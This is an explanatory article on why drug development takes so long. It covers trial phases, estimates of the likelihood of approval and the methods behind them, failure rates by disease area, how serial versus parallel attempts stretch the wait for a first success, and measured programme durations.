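# How clinical trial failure rates lengthen drug development, and whether AI faces the same problem

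## How a drug reaches approval and why failures add time

Drug development means finding a substance that treats or prevents a disease and gathering enough evidence of its safety and benefit for a regulator to approve its sale. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A candidate drug goes through laboratory research, animal studies, three phases of trials in people, and a review of all the evidence, in that order. Any series of tests like this, in which some candidates drop out at each stage, is a validation funnel.

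Published figures for development time usually describe only drugs that were approved. Patients whose disease has no treatment also wait through the failed attempts, which together can take far longer than the approved drug's trials.

### From target to candidate

Most modern projects begin with a target, the molecule in the body or in a germ that a drug should act on. The idea may come from a new insight into how a disease works or, as Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* notes, from testing many compounds for a useful effect. According to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021), companies since the 1990s have tended to use genetics to pick a target and automated tests to find compounds that bind to it. Chemists then adjust the best compounds until they have a molecule that binds tightly and is absorbed and cleared by the body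 at an acceptable rate.

The choice of target is the weak point. Zhu, who works at the drug company Astellas, argues that the link between a single target and a disease is often weaker than developers think. The body also tends to have more than one way to produce the same result, so a drug can hit its target and still do little for the patient.

The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case about a fictional company with a diabetes drug, describes a process that begins with tens of thousands of potential drugs. Most of those that reach animal testing are never tested in people. Before the first human trial, the company must file an application that includes at least short toxicity studies in two animal species, tests for effects on organs such as the heart and liver, and a check for genetic damage. The company must also explain how it makes the drug and what it plans to do in the trial. The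 FDA then has 30 days to object.

A candidate is a drug or vaccine that a company has chosen to test in people, and a programme is the development of one candidate for one disease. A company that tests one drug against three cancers therefore has three programmes, and two can fail while the third succeeds. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) count programmes the same way in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*.

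### The trials and the review

Two FDA pages for patients, *Step 3* and *Step 4*, give rough sizes and lengths for the stages that follow. The teaching case gives the figure for laboratory and animal work.

| Stage | Main question | People | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Is the compound active, and safe enough to try in a person? | None | 3 to 6 years |
| Phase I | How much can people tolerate, and what does the body do with the drug? | 20 to 100 | Several months |
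| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients, and what are the common side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase III | Does it benefit a defined group of patients, and what rarer harms appear? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |
| Regulatory review | Does the evidence as a whole justify sale? | No new trial unless the FDA asks for one | 6 to 10 months |

Phase I trials often enroll healthy volunteers, but trials of cancer drugs enroll patients with the cancer being treated. Researchers use Phase I to learn enough about dose and side effects to design a sound Phase II. Any evidence they get about whether the drug works is incidental.

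Phase II is the first controlled test of the idea behind the drug. Under the federal regulation that defines the phases, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, its purpose is to evaluate effectiveness, but the FDA tells patients that these studies are too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial. A good Phase II result is therefore a reason to pay for a much larger trial, but it doesn't establish that the drug works.

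Phase II is also the stage that programmes are least likely to survive. Zhu cites a review of 44 Phase II programmes at Pfizer, of which 10 advanced. Most of the failures came from lack of effect, but in 43% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had tested the drug's mechanism adequately. They looked for evidence that the drug had reached the right place in the body, bound to its target and produced a measurable effect there. Of the 14 programmes with all of that evidence, 8 went on to Phase III, compared with none of the 12 that had only part of it or none. This is a small sample from one company, but it suggests that a trial can take years without confirming the target or ruling it out, so somebody has to test it again.

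Phase III trials supply the main evidence for approval. The FDA long expected two of them because a drug that does nothing has about 250 chances in 10,000 of passing one trial by luck, but only about 6 in 10,000 of passing two. Prasad and Makary (2026) give these figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, but they also announce, writing for the FDA, that the default will become one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on the drug's mechanism. They argue that developers now know far more about how a candidate works before they test it, so few candidates resemble the ineffective drug in the calculation. The agency can still ask for two trials. In June 2026 HHS, the US health department, described draft FDA guidance more cautiously, saying that one late-stage trial is generally enough "in many cases". The time saved depends on whether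 the company would have run its two trials one after the other or at the same time.

The company then submits all its data to the FDA, which takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, staff go through the data, inspect trial sites for signs of fabrication, and approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more information. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found that drugs that missed approval in the first round of review but were eventually approved spent an extra 829 days under review.

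Although the phases are numbered in order, US federal regulations (eCFR) allow them to overlap, and some companies continue straight from Phase I into Phase II.

Attrition is the loss of programmes, for any reason, between the start of trials and approval. A programme can end without a bad result. Wong and colleagues, for example, count a programme as terminated if its trial met its objectives but the company chose not to continue, whether because it lacked money or because the market had changed. According to industry figures that Zhu quotes, roughly one programme in ten that enters Phase I reaches approval.

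### Three clocks

People who ask how long a drug takes may mean any of three durations, and much of the confusion about delay in medicine comes from mixing them up.

Wong and colleagues used records of about 186,000 trials between 2000 and 2015 to calculate the median length of a single trial, which was 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 in Phase II and 3.8 in Phase III. The Phase I and Phase II medians are much longer than the FDA's ranges. A likely reason is that the records run from the opening of a trial to its close, including the months spent finding participants. A phase can also include several trials, and the average programme in their data had 1.7 trials in Phase I, 2.0 in Phase II and 2.8 in Phase III.

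Most published timelines measure the time from when the first person receives a candidate drug to its approval. Brown and colleagues found a median of 8.3 years, with a range from under 5 years to over 20, for new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. Their analysis covered 405 of the 440 drugs approved, because the other 35 had missing dates. *Accelerating Drug Development*, a paper by Smith, Hart and colleagues from the health-data company IQVIA, reports about 8 years for drugs first approved anywhere in the world from 2020 to 2024. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports that a broader industry measure reached a median of 10 years in 2025, and names the gaps between trials as one cause.

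(The three trial medians also happen to add up to 8.3 years. That is mostly coincidence. The sum leaves out the gaps between trials and the review, includes trials of drugs that failed, and treats trials that overlapped as though they had run in sequence.)

Brown's team and Smith's both started with a list of approved drugs and worked backwards. This is a sensible way to learn how long success takes, and Brown and colleagues state that they studied successful programmes. But a candidate that a company abandoned in Phase II in 2014 has no approval date, so it is on neither list. The median therefore leaves out the years spent on such candidates, however many there were.

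The goal clock starts with the first serious attempt at a goal, such as a drug against a particular target or a vaccine against a particular germ, and stops at the first approval that meets it. It includes the time spent on every failure in between, so it can run much longer than the programme clock. For example, Smith and colleagues report that sotorasib, a lung cancer drug from Amgen, took about 2.8 years from first human dose to approval in 2021, one of the fastest programmes on record. It was also the first drug the FDA approved against the protein KRAS. The 2.8 years exclude all earlier work on KRAS, which researchers had recognised as a cancer target long before the first patient took sotorasib in 2018.

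A programme's measured development time also excludes the time spent on earlier successful drugs. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, took only 1,043 days, but it was part of its maker's fourth approval for the disease. Brown and colleagues note that each of the previous three took more than 2,000 days, and they credit elexacaftor's speed partly to the experience gained from those drugs.

Good figures are scarce for the time from the first serious attempt at a treatment goal to an approved drug, partly because somebody has to judge which attempt was the first serious one. *Drug Discovery*, a page by the consultancy Alacrita, cites Bentley University research that found an average of about 30 years from founding scientific discovery to approved drug. That figure is second-hand, and it starts too early for this purpose, since years may pass after a discovery before anyone tries to make a drug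 from it. Even so, the time from first serious attempt to approval could still be well over eight years. Any average would also leave out goals that nobody has reached, such as treating the cognitive impairment that comes with schizophrenia, for which no drug had been approved when Zhu wrote in 2021.

### What failures do to the wait

To see the effect of failure without the details of medicine, suppose a test takes one year and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of passing, regardless of how the others turn out.

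Attempts are serial when each begins only after the last has failed. Getting one pass takes ten attempts on average, so at a year each the average wait is ten years. The wait varies widely by chance. About half of searches end within seven years, and about one in eight still has no pass after twenty.

If ten attempts start together, each with a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in the first year is 65%. The other 35% is the chance that all ten fail. It takes 22 parallel attempts to raise the chance of at least one success to 90%, and 44 to raise it to 99%. With 44 running at once, the wait for a success is almost always one year.

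The time multiplier puts the difference in one number. It is the expected time to a first success divided by the time that one successful attempt takes. Here a successful attempt takes one year, so the multiplier is the same number as the average wait in years:

| Attempts started each year | Chance of a pass in the first year | Average wait | Time multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 10 |
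| 5 | 41% | 2.4 years | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 years | 1.5 |
| 22 | 90% | 1.1 years | 1.1 |
| 44 | 99% | 1.0 year | 1.0 |

In every row, the attempt that passed took one year, so looking only at that attempt would give one year for all five cases, including the one in which people waited ten. Likewise, the median of eight years for approved drugs does not measure the time needed to get a drug. With the same median, the wait can be short or very long, depending on how many attempts failed first and how many ran at the same time.

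Searching faster costs more because it means funding more attempts. The serial search requires ten attempts on average, while the fastest search in the table requires 44 in its first year alone, most of them unnecessary in hindsight. A company or government will fund that many only if it has enough plausible candidates and values the years saved.

The multiplier of ten can't be applied directly to drugs to give a wait of eighty years. Many failed programmes stop before Phase III and so take less time than a success, and companies around the world run many programmes at once. Both facts shorten the wait. But the example also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If 44 candidates all rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease, running them together is little better than running one.

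Whether AI systems face the same problem on their way to reliable use depends on how often they fail their tests and how soon a developer can start again after a failure.

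## Estimating the chance that a candidate is approved

The one-in-ten chance in that example is close to the figure people usually quote for real drugs. Researchers call this figure the likelihood of approval, meaning the share of programmes entering Phase I that eventually gain approval. Published estimates run from under 7% to over 14%. One approval takes about fifteen programmes at the low end and about seven at the high end, so the choice of estimate can double the expected number of failures per approval.

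Part of that range reflects real differences between companies, diseases and periods. Much of the rest comes from how researchers count.

### What the researchers have to decide

A drug tested against three cancers and approved for one counts as one success out of one if researchers count drugs, but one out of three if they count programmes. Others count only each drug's lead indication, usually the disease for which its development is furthest along. Wong and colleagues found that 21.6% of lead programmes reached approval, compared with 13.8% of all programmes. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas, Craighead and colleagues, 2014) reported 15.3% and 10.4%. Companies may start with the disease where a drug has the best chance, which would raise the rate for lead programmes. Identifying the lead in hindsight probably raises it too, because a programme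 that keeps passing trials is more likely to end up furthest along. For someone waiting for a treatment for one disease, the programme is the right unit, because approval for a different disease doesn't end the wait.

The next decision is which years to cover. The cleanest approach is to take every drug that entered trials in certain years and follow each one until it succeeds or stops. *Clinical development of new drugs for adults and children with cancer, 2010-2020* (Arfè, Narang and colleagues, 2023) started with such a group, the cancer drugs that began testing in 2010–2015. However, a full answer takes more than a decade. Most estimates instead use every programme that finished a phase within a set period, whatever year it began. This combines the Phase I results of recent drugs with the Phase III results of older ones, much as life expectancy combines one year's death rates at every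 age. The resulting estimate is more up to date, but it may not match the success rate of any actual group of drugs.

Researchers must also define failure, and a missed trial goal is a poor definition. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026) describes a Phase II trial of diranersen, an Alzheimer's drug, that missed its main goal. The drug's maker, Biogen, still plans later-stage trials because the drug lowered markers of the protein tau and showed signs of slowing decline. If those trials begin, most success-rate studies will count diranersen as having passed Phase II. Theravance, by contrast, gave up on ampreloxetine, a drug for a blood pressure disorder, when it missed its main goal in Phase III. Most studies also count a drug as a failure if its maker drops it for commercial reasons after a good trial. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* instead separates medical failures, where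 a drug was unsafe or missed its main goal, from commercial failures, where two years passed with no further development.

Finally, companies don't always announce that they have abandoned a programme, so researchers have to decide how long it must be inactive before they count it as abandoned. Wong and colleagues treat a programme as abandoned if nothing follows within 360 days of its last Phase I trial, 540 days of its last Phase II trial or 900 days of its last Phase III trial. The 900 days allow about six months to prepare an application and two years for the FDA to review it.

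Any cut-off tends to inflate success rates near the end of the data, because a programme that advanced last month already counts as a success, while one that stalled last month doesn't yet count as a failure. Wong and colleagues warn that their rates for 2015, the last year they cover, are very likely too high for this reason.

### Multiplying the phases

The usual method starts with transition probabilities. A transition probability is the share of programmes in one phase that go on to the next. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives them for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. Chancellor works for Citeline, a company that sells data on drug trials. The rates are 47.3% for Phase I, 28.0% for Phase II, 55.0% for Phase III and 91.8% for regulatory review. Multiplying them gives the likelihood of approval:

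0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%

For 1,000 programmes entering Phase I, the same rates work out as follows:

| Stage | Programmes entering | Programmes stopping | Chance of approval on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1,000 | 527 | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 473 | 341 | 14.1% |
| Phase III | 132 | 59 | 50.5% |
| Regulatory review | 73 | 6 | 91.8% |
| Approved | 67 | | |

Phase II has the lowest pass rate, but more programmes end in Phase I because more enter it. Only about 6% of the original 1,000 programmes fail in Phase III, but these failures cost the most. A drug that reaches Phase III still has only an even chance of approval.

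The multiplication is sound if the database records passes and failures equally well. Often it doesn't.

### Why the same data can give 6.9% or 13.8%

Wong and colleagues applied two methods to the same records. The phase-by-phase method, the multiplication above, gave a likelihood of approval of 6.9%, while their own path-by-path method gave 13.8%.

The two methods differ in how they handle missing phases. Sometimes a drug reaches Phase III with no record of a Phase II trial, either because the record is missing or because the company skipped the phase, as Biogen did with aducanumab, another Alzheimer's drug. The phase-by-phase method counts only recorded transitions. The path-by-path method follows each programme from start to finish and counts the missing phase as passed, on the reasoning that a drug in Phase III must have got through Phase II or had results good enough to skip it.

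For any one phase, let N be the number of programmes with a record in that phase, and M the number with no record there that must have passed because they appear later. Let R be the number still running, and P the number that reached the next phase, including M. Then:

phase-by-phase rate = (P − M) ÷ (N − R)

path-by-path rate = P ÷ (N + M − R)

In an invented example, 40 programmes have a Phase II record. None is still running, and 12 went on to Phase III. Another 20 programmes are in Phase III with no Phase II record. The phase-by-phase rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%, while the path-by-path rate is 32 out of 60, or 53%.

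Both figures may be wrong. The phase-by-phase method leaves out 20 programmes that certainly got through Phase II. The path-by-path method counts them, but it misses unrecorded failures, because it infers an unrecorded Phase II trial from the drug's appearance in Phase III, and a drug that failed never gets there. If there were also 20 unrecorded failures, the true rate would be 32 out of 80, or 40%.

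The likelihood of approval itself is less exposed to this problem than the Phase II rate is. To get it, Wong and colleagues count approvals directly instead of multiplying the phases:

likelihood of approval = approvals ÷ (N₁ + M₁ − R₁ − R₂ − R₃)

The small numbers stand for the phases. A programme with a Phase I record and an unrecorded Phase II failure still counts in the denominator, so only programmes that failed without leaving any record can inflate the result.

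But this formula is biased in the other direction. Its denominator leaves out programmes still in Phase III, which have already passed Phases I and II, but includes programmes that began at the same time and failed quickly.

The effect is large for cancer drugs. Wong and colleagues' table gives them three transition probabilities of 57.6%, 32.7% and 35.5%, which multiply to 6.7%, but a likelihood of approval of 3.4%. The counts in the table imply that about 4,400 cancer programmes had passed Phase I and were still running when the data ended. Multiplying the probabilities means assuming that these programmes will do as well as those that have finished. The 3.4% figure leaves them out, so it is probably too low.

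For all diseases together, multiplying the path-by-path rates gives about 19%, well above the published 13.8%. (This uses a Phase II rate of 49%, calculated from the table's counts for each disease. The 58.3% printed in the paper is the infectious disease figure, apparently repeated by mistake.) One bias therefore raises the 13.8% and another lowers it, and they may not cancel.

### The main estimates

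The best-known figures come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database that Citeline now runs. Hay and colleagues used it for the estimate behind the common claim that one in ten candidates is approved. BIO, a biotechnology trade association, followed with *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016) and a later edition covering 2011–2020. Chancellor extended the series to 2023.

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted drugs without dividing them by phase. Eighteen large companies tested 2,092 active ingredients between 2006 and 2022, and the FDA approved 274 new drugs from those companies in the same years.

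| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Method | Likelihood of approval | Entrants per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | Programmes | Phase-by-phase | 10.4% | 10 |
| BIO | 2006–2015 | Programmes | Phase-by-phase | 9.6% | 10 |
| BIO, later edition | 2011–2020 | Programmes | Phase-by-phase | 7.9% | 13 |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Programmes | Phase-by-phase | 6.7% | 15 |
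| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Programmes | Phase-by-phase | 6.9% | 14 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Programmes | Path-by-path | 13.8% | 7 |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | Drugs at 18 large companies | Approvals divided by entrants | 14.3% (range 8% to 23%) | 7 |

The first four rows share a database and a method, so they are easy to compare but are not four independent confirmations of a figure near 10%.

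Skipped phases and missing Phase II records don't affect Schuhmacher and colleagues' approach. But their 14.3% is an average of 18 company rates, so a company with 29 drugs counts as much as one with 234. Dividing all the approvals by all the drugs gives 13.1%. The rates for single companies are also based on few approvals. Novo Nordisk's rate is 20.7% because 6 of its 29 drugs were approved, and with two fewer approvals it would have been 13.8%.

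This estimate is higher than the Biomedtracker figures for several reasons. It counts drugs, so a drug approved for one disease is a success even if it failed in others. Schuhmacher and colleagues also suggest that small biotechnology companies have less experience and take bigger risks than large ones. Buying drugs from outside may also raise the estimate. They note that large companies obtained 65% of their newly approved drugs this way between 2015 and 2021. A company that buys a drug after a promising trial gains a likely success, while the drugs that nobody wanted to buy stay on other companies' records.

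The approvals and trial entries also don't cover exactly the same drugs. A drug approved in 2006 entered trials before the count began, and many drugs that entered trials in 2020 were still in them when the count ended. The two errors roughly cancel if companies start testing a similar number of drugs each year. If that number is growing, the estimate is too low.

For a programme picked at random from the whole industry, 10% is a reasonable working estimate of the chance of approval, provided that any calculation that uses it is also repeated with 7% and 14%.

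### Differences between diseases

The average approval rate for all diseases can be very different from the rate for a particular disease. In Wong and colleagues' data, the likelihood of approval ran from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Chancellor found a narrower range, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for drugs that treat blood disorders.

| Disease area | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Chancellor, 2014–2023 |
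|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Autoimmune disease | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease (drugs) | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| Heart and circulation | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Eye disease | 32.6% | 11.2% |
| All diseases | 13.8% | 6.7% |

(Chancellor's infectious disease figure may include vaccines, which Wong and colleagues list separately.)

The difference in method explains why most of the figures in the second column are lower, but not why the diseases rank differently. Heart drugs were approved at almost twice the average rate in one dataset and slightly below the average rate in the other. Cancer is near the bottom in both, so its low ranking looks reliable. The other rankings may depend on the period covered or on how each database groups diseases.

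Cancer also lowers the overall average substantially, because it made up 42% of the programmes that Wong and colleagues counted. Excluding cancer raises their estimate of the likelihood of approval from 13.8% to 20.9%. The average can therefore change when companies shift between diseases, even if the success rate for each disease stays the same. For example, if cancer drugs succeed 5% of the time and other drugs 10%, raising the share of cancer programmes from 30% to 50% lowers the average from 8.5% to 7.5%.

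The estimated likelihood of approval can depend as much on definitions as on biology. For rare-disease drugs, BIO's 2016 report estimated it at 25.3%, while Wong and colleagues estimated 6.2%. BIO had excluded rare cancers. When Wong and colleagues did the same, their estimate rose to 13.6%, and they attributed the remaining gap to method.

Even the approval rate for the right disease area may be too high for a candidate aimed at a long-unsolved problem. The rate combines such first attempts with improved versions of drugs that already work, and the first attempts presumably fail more often. Chancellor cites Alzheimer's as a disease where low success rates have discouraged investment.

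### Whether success rates are falling

Biomedtracker's estimates fall in each successive window, from 10.4% to 6.7%. The method stayed the same, so it can't explain the fall, but the database has grown and may now include more small programmes that failed. The last two windows overlap by seven years, so the drop among the newest programmes must be steeper than the drop in the averages.

More than half of the fall between those two windows came from Phase I, where the pass rate dropped from 52.0% to 47.3%. Chancellor's three-year figures show a much larger drop, from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies now enrolling more patients in Phase I and looking for early signs that a drug works, so that they stop weak candidates sooner.

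The pass rates in Phases II and III fell too, even though drugs that survived a stricter Phase I should do better later on. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a shorter version of the paper, acknowledges that Phase I is still mainly a safety test and that early stopping doesn't fully explain the drop. The other suggested causes are that companies have used up the easier targets, that new drugs have to beat good existing ones, and that more programmes are in cancer and in crowded fields.

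Other data show that the chance of approval fell, but not steadily. *Trends in clinical success rates* (Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, 2016), which the consultancy McKinsey funded, reports that the chance of getting from Phase I to launch fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then recovered to 11.6% in 2012–2014. Wong and colleagues, who used the phase-by-phase method to measure the trend, found a fall from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then a rise, which their incomplete final year exaggerates.

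Success rates have been low and fairly flat in recent years. Xtalks cites an analysis in which the overall rate has stayed around 5%. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reported that the Phase III success rate improved in 2024. A year later, Roland (2026) wrote in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry were unchanged.

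The longest record is in *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), which collects 60 published failure rates for periods between 1963 and 2017. On average, about 10% of candidates succeeded in the 1960s, 20% in the 1980s and 9% in the 2010s. The early figures are less reliable because many come from surveys of fewer than 100 drugs, and some drugs are counted in several of the later studies. Still, the figures suggest that success rates were unusually high in the 1970s and 1980s, and that a rate near 10% is not new.

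The evidence that the likelihood of approval has fallen since the 1990s is stronger than the evidence that it is still falling. A likelihood of 10.4% means about ten programmes for each approval, while 6.7% means about fifteen. Patients did not necessarily wait longer as a result, because companies also started more programmes.

### Why programmes stop

Filipova and colleagues also collected published reasons for failures between 1963 and 2016. On average, 77% of failures had a biological reason, mostly that the drug didn't work well enough or wasn't safe, and about 23% had a commercial, strategic or undisclosed reason. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign against animal experiments or for companies that develop alternatives, and they use the result to argue that animal tests predict human responses poorly.

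A critic, Groenen, replied that a biological failure can come from a human decision, such as choosing the wrong target. In response, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) accept in *Six decades of evidence* that the 77% describes reported reasons and doesn't establish the underlying cause. They also cite figures that attribute 57% of late-stage failures to lack of effect, 17% to safety and 22% to commercial reasons. "Lack of effect" can mean that the theory of the disease was wrong, or only that the dose or the choice of patients was wrong. A developer planning the next attempt needs to know which it was, but the published reason rarely makes that clear.

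A newer analysis seems to contradict these figures. According to a press release from Epistemic AI (2026), whose staff led the work using the company's software, the study appeared in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2025 and covered 3,180 Phase II and III trials that companies terminated between 2013 and 2023. The termination rate doubled over the period, from 11% to 22%, and business reasons, such as mergers and changes of priority, overtook lack of effect as the leading cause.

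The two findings are compatible because they are about different events. A terminated trial stopped early. If a trial runs to its planned end and shows that the drug does nothing, the programme fails but the trial counts as completed. Wong and colleagues found that 81% of Phase II trials were completed, although far fewer than 81% of programmes get through Phase II. Many programmes must therefore fail after a completed trial, and an analysis of terminations doesn't count these failures.

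The reasons companies give for stopping trials may also be incomplete or misleading. Clinical Trials Arena reports that companies gave no specific reason for 24.1% of the trials they terminated between 2010 and 2021. The US trials register records the reason as free text. EMBL, a European biology laboratory, describes a project that used machine learning to sort the explanations for 28,842 stopped trials. A company with weak early results and a strong competitor could truthfully write "business decision" and leave out the results.

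A company that stops developing a drug for purely commercial reasons hasn't shown that the drug doesn't work. The target is as promising as before, and another company can take up the drug without repeating the laboratory work. Xtalks mentions Biossil, a Toronto company that recently raised about $70 million and uses AI to look for good candidates among drugs that didn't make it through their original trials. But if nobody takes up the drug, patients wait as long as they would after a scientific failure.

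Programmes that end for commercial reasons can also make finding a first treatment look harder than it was. Norstella notes that companies drop many drugs that are neither the first nor the best of their kind. If a company abandons a programme because a competitor's drug has already been approved, a first treatment already exists, but the abandoned programme still lowers the estimated likelihood of approval.

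By a rough calculation, leaving out commercial failures would raise Chancellor's figure of 6.7% to about 8.6% if they made up 23.5% of all failures, and to 12.6% if they made up half. Both results are slightly low, because some of the programmes left out had already passed a phase and had better than average prospects. Most candidates would still fail even if no company ever stopped one for commercial reasons.

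### Errors to look for in a quoted rate

A quoted success rate may describe individual trials rather than whole programmes. Citeline (2026) reports that average trial success rose from 31% in 2024 to 42% in 2025, but a programme usually has to succeed in several trials. The average also covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, which favours diseases where more trials succeeded.

People also often confuse rates that start at different points. Wong and colleagues point out that the figures of 1% to 3% that people sometimes quote are lower because they don't start at Phase I. A rate for a single phase can make approval seem more likely than it is. For example, Roland gives a rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, but it covers only Phase I.

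Very high rates often come from very small groups. In one of Wong and colleagues' tables, heart drugs tested in patients selected by a biological marker have an 85.7% likelihood of approval. That figure is based on seven programmes in Phase I, five in Phase II and two in Phase III.

Phase-by-phase rates should multiply to the stated total. Wong and colleagues' rates (38.8%, 38.2% and 59.0%) multiply to 8.7%, not the 6.9% printed beside them, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

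Finally, a higher rate is not always better. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%, but it sold nearly $200 billion worth of Humira, a drug approved for many diseases. The rate includes only each drug's first approval. Chancellor adds that a company could raise its success rate by developing only close copies of existing drugs, which would not help patients whose disease has no treatment.

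## Measuring how long successful and failed programmes take

Calculating the waiting time for a success requires both the success rate and the length of each attempt. Successful and failed programmes take different amounts of time, so each type needs its own estimate.

For a success, the most useful interval runs from the start of one phase to the start of the next, because it already includes any gap between trials. Let s₁ be the time from the start of Phase I to the start of Phase II, s₂ the time from there to the start of Phase III, s₃ the time from there to the application for approval, and r the time under review. Then:

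time for a success = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + r

A failing programme uses only part of this. If it stops in Phase II after spending a time f₂ there:

time for a failure in Phase II = s₁ + f₂

Good figures exist for everything in the first formula, but there is much less data on f₂ and its equivalents in the other phases.

### From first trial to approval

Brown and colleagues found a median development time of 8.3 years for new drugs, which is a good starting estimate of how long a successful programme takes. They also estimated that, with other factors held equal, accelerated approval was associated with a development time 3.0 years shorter (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5 years). Under this scheme, the FDA accepts an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company confirms the benefit later.

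Some of those three years come from measuring to accelerated approval instead of full approval. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, received accelerated approval 984 days after it entered trials and full approval more than 16 months later. Drugs that qualify for accelerated approval also tend to have strong early results, so an ordinary drug probably couldn't save three years the same way.

Orphan status, which the FDA gives to drugs for rare diseases, was associated with an extra 1.5 years of development. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because companies struggle to find enough patients. Yet *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites a typical time of only 7.2 years for new orphan drugs. Both findings can be right because the 1.5-year estimate adjusts for accelerated approval, which many orphan drugs also get.

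A second round of review was associated with an extra 1.8 years between first trial and approval. Such rounds are common. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a study of 302 applications for new drugs, of which the FDA turned down 151 at the first attempt. Of those 151, 71 later won approval, a median of 435 days after the failed submission. Problems with the failed applications included uncertainty about the best dose and trials in patients unlike those who would use the drug.

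These effects help to explain why successful drugs differ so much in speed. Smith and colleagues give the spread for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, in years from the first Phase I trial:

| Disease area | Fastest tenth, under | Fastest quarter, under | Median | Slowest quarter, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| Immune disease | 6.2 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
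| Infectious disease, without COVID-19 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |

Even these times depend on correctly identifying when a programme began. The cancer drug Loqtorzi seemed exceptionally fast to develop until Smith and colleagues found earlier Phase I work in another country.

An expected wait is a sum of averages, not medians, and a few very slow programmes can pull the average above the median. Adams and Brantner (2003), in *New Drug Development*, found an average of just under 8 years for drugs that entered trials from 1989 to 2002. The orphan drug paper cites about 10.5 years for 2011–2020. Eight years is a reasonable figure for a successful programme, but any calculation is worth repeating with ten.

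### The rise in 2025

IQVIA's broader measure of development time has already reached ten years. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive, gives 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025, which matches the 2022 peak. The time a trial takes to enrol its participants rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

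If a programme enrols patients once in each phase, slower enrolment adds about four months in all. This delay and the longer gaps together account for roughly half of the 13-month rise.

The institute reports that cancer trials enrolled faster than before but made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. Cancer trials are slow to fill, so their larger share raised the overall enrolment figure. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) likewise attributes the rise largely to the volume of cancer trials, so the higher figure doesn't mean that recruiting became harder.

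Some of the jump may also come from revised data. A year earlier, *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) had given the 2024 figures as 9.3 years for development and 15.9 months for enrolment. Measured from those figures, development time rose by 0.7 years instead of 1.1, and enrolment time hardly changed. A revision can be more than a third as large as one year's change, so a single year's change is weak evidence of a trend.

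Roland put the gaps between trials at 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, when the pandemic was still causing delays. During a gap, the company analyses results, plans the next trial, raises money and prepares hospitals. This adds to development time even though no patient is receiving the drug in a trial.

Smith and colleagues' median is about two years shorter than IQVIA's latest figure. They distinguish the actual times they measured for each drug from broader programme measures, which may include planning, start-up and close-out between phases.

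### Why trial lengths don't add up to a programme

Adding up the typical trial lengths for the three phases can greatly underestimate or overestimate how long a programme takes.

Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, give average trial lengths of 1.19 years in Phase I, 2.49 in Phase II and 2.37 in Phase III. They describe the sum, 6.05 years, as the time from Phase I to approval, but it includes only one trial per phase and leaves out the gaps after trials and the regulatory review. With median lengths, their total falls to 4.3 years, about half of what Brown and colleagues measured for real drugs. More than half of the trials in Conter and Ion's data had academic sponsors, many of whom weren't trying to get a drug approved.

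The opposite error comes from adding the full length of each phase. Companies often begin the next phase before every trial in the last one has closed. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, reproduce averages from a 2016 study by DiMasi and colleagues that separate the two intervals:

| Phase | Full length of the phase | Time until the next step begins |
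|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 33.1 months | 19.8 months |
| Phase II | 37.9 months | 30.3 months |
| Phase III | 45.1 months | 30.7 months |
| Total | 116.1 months | 80.8 months |

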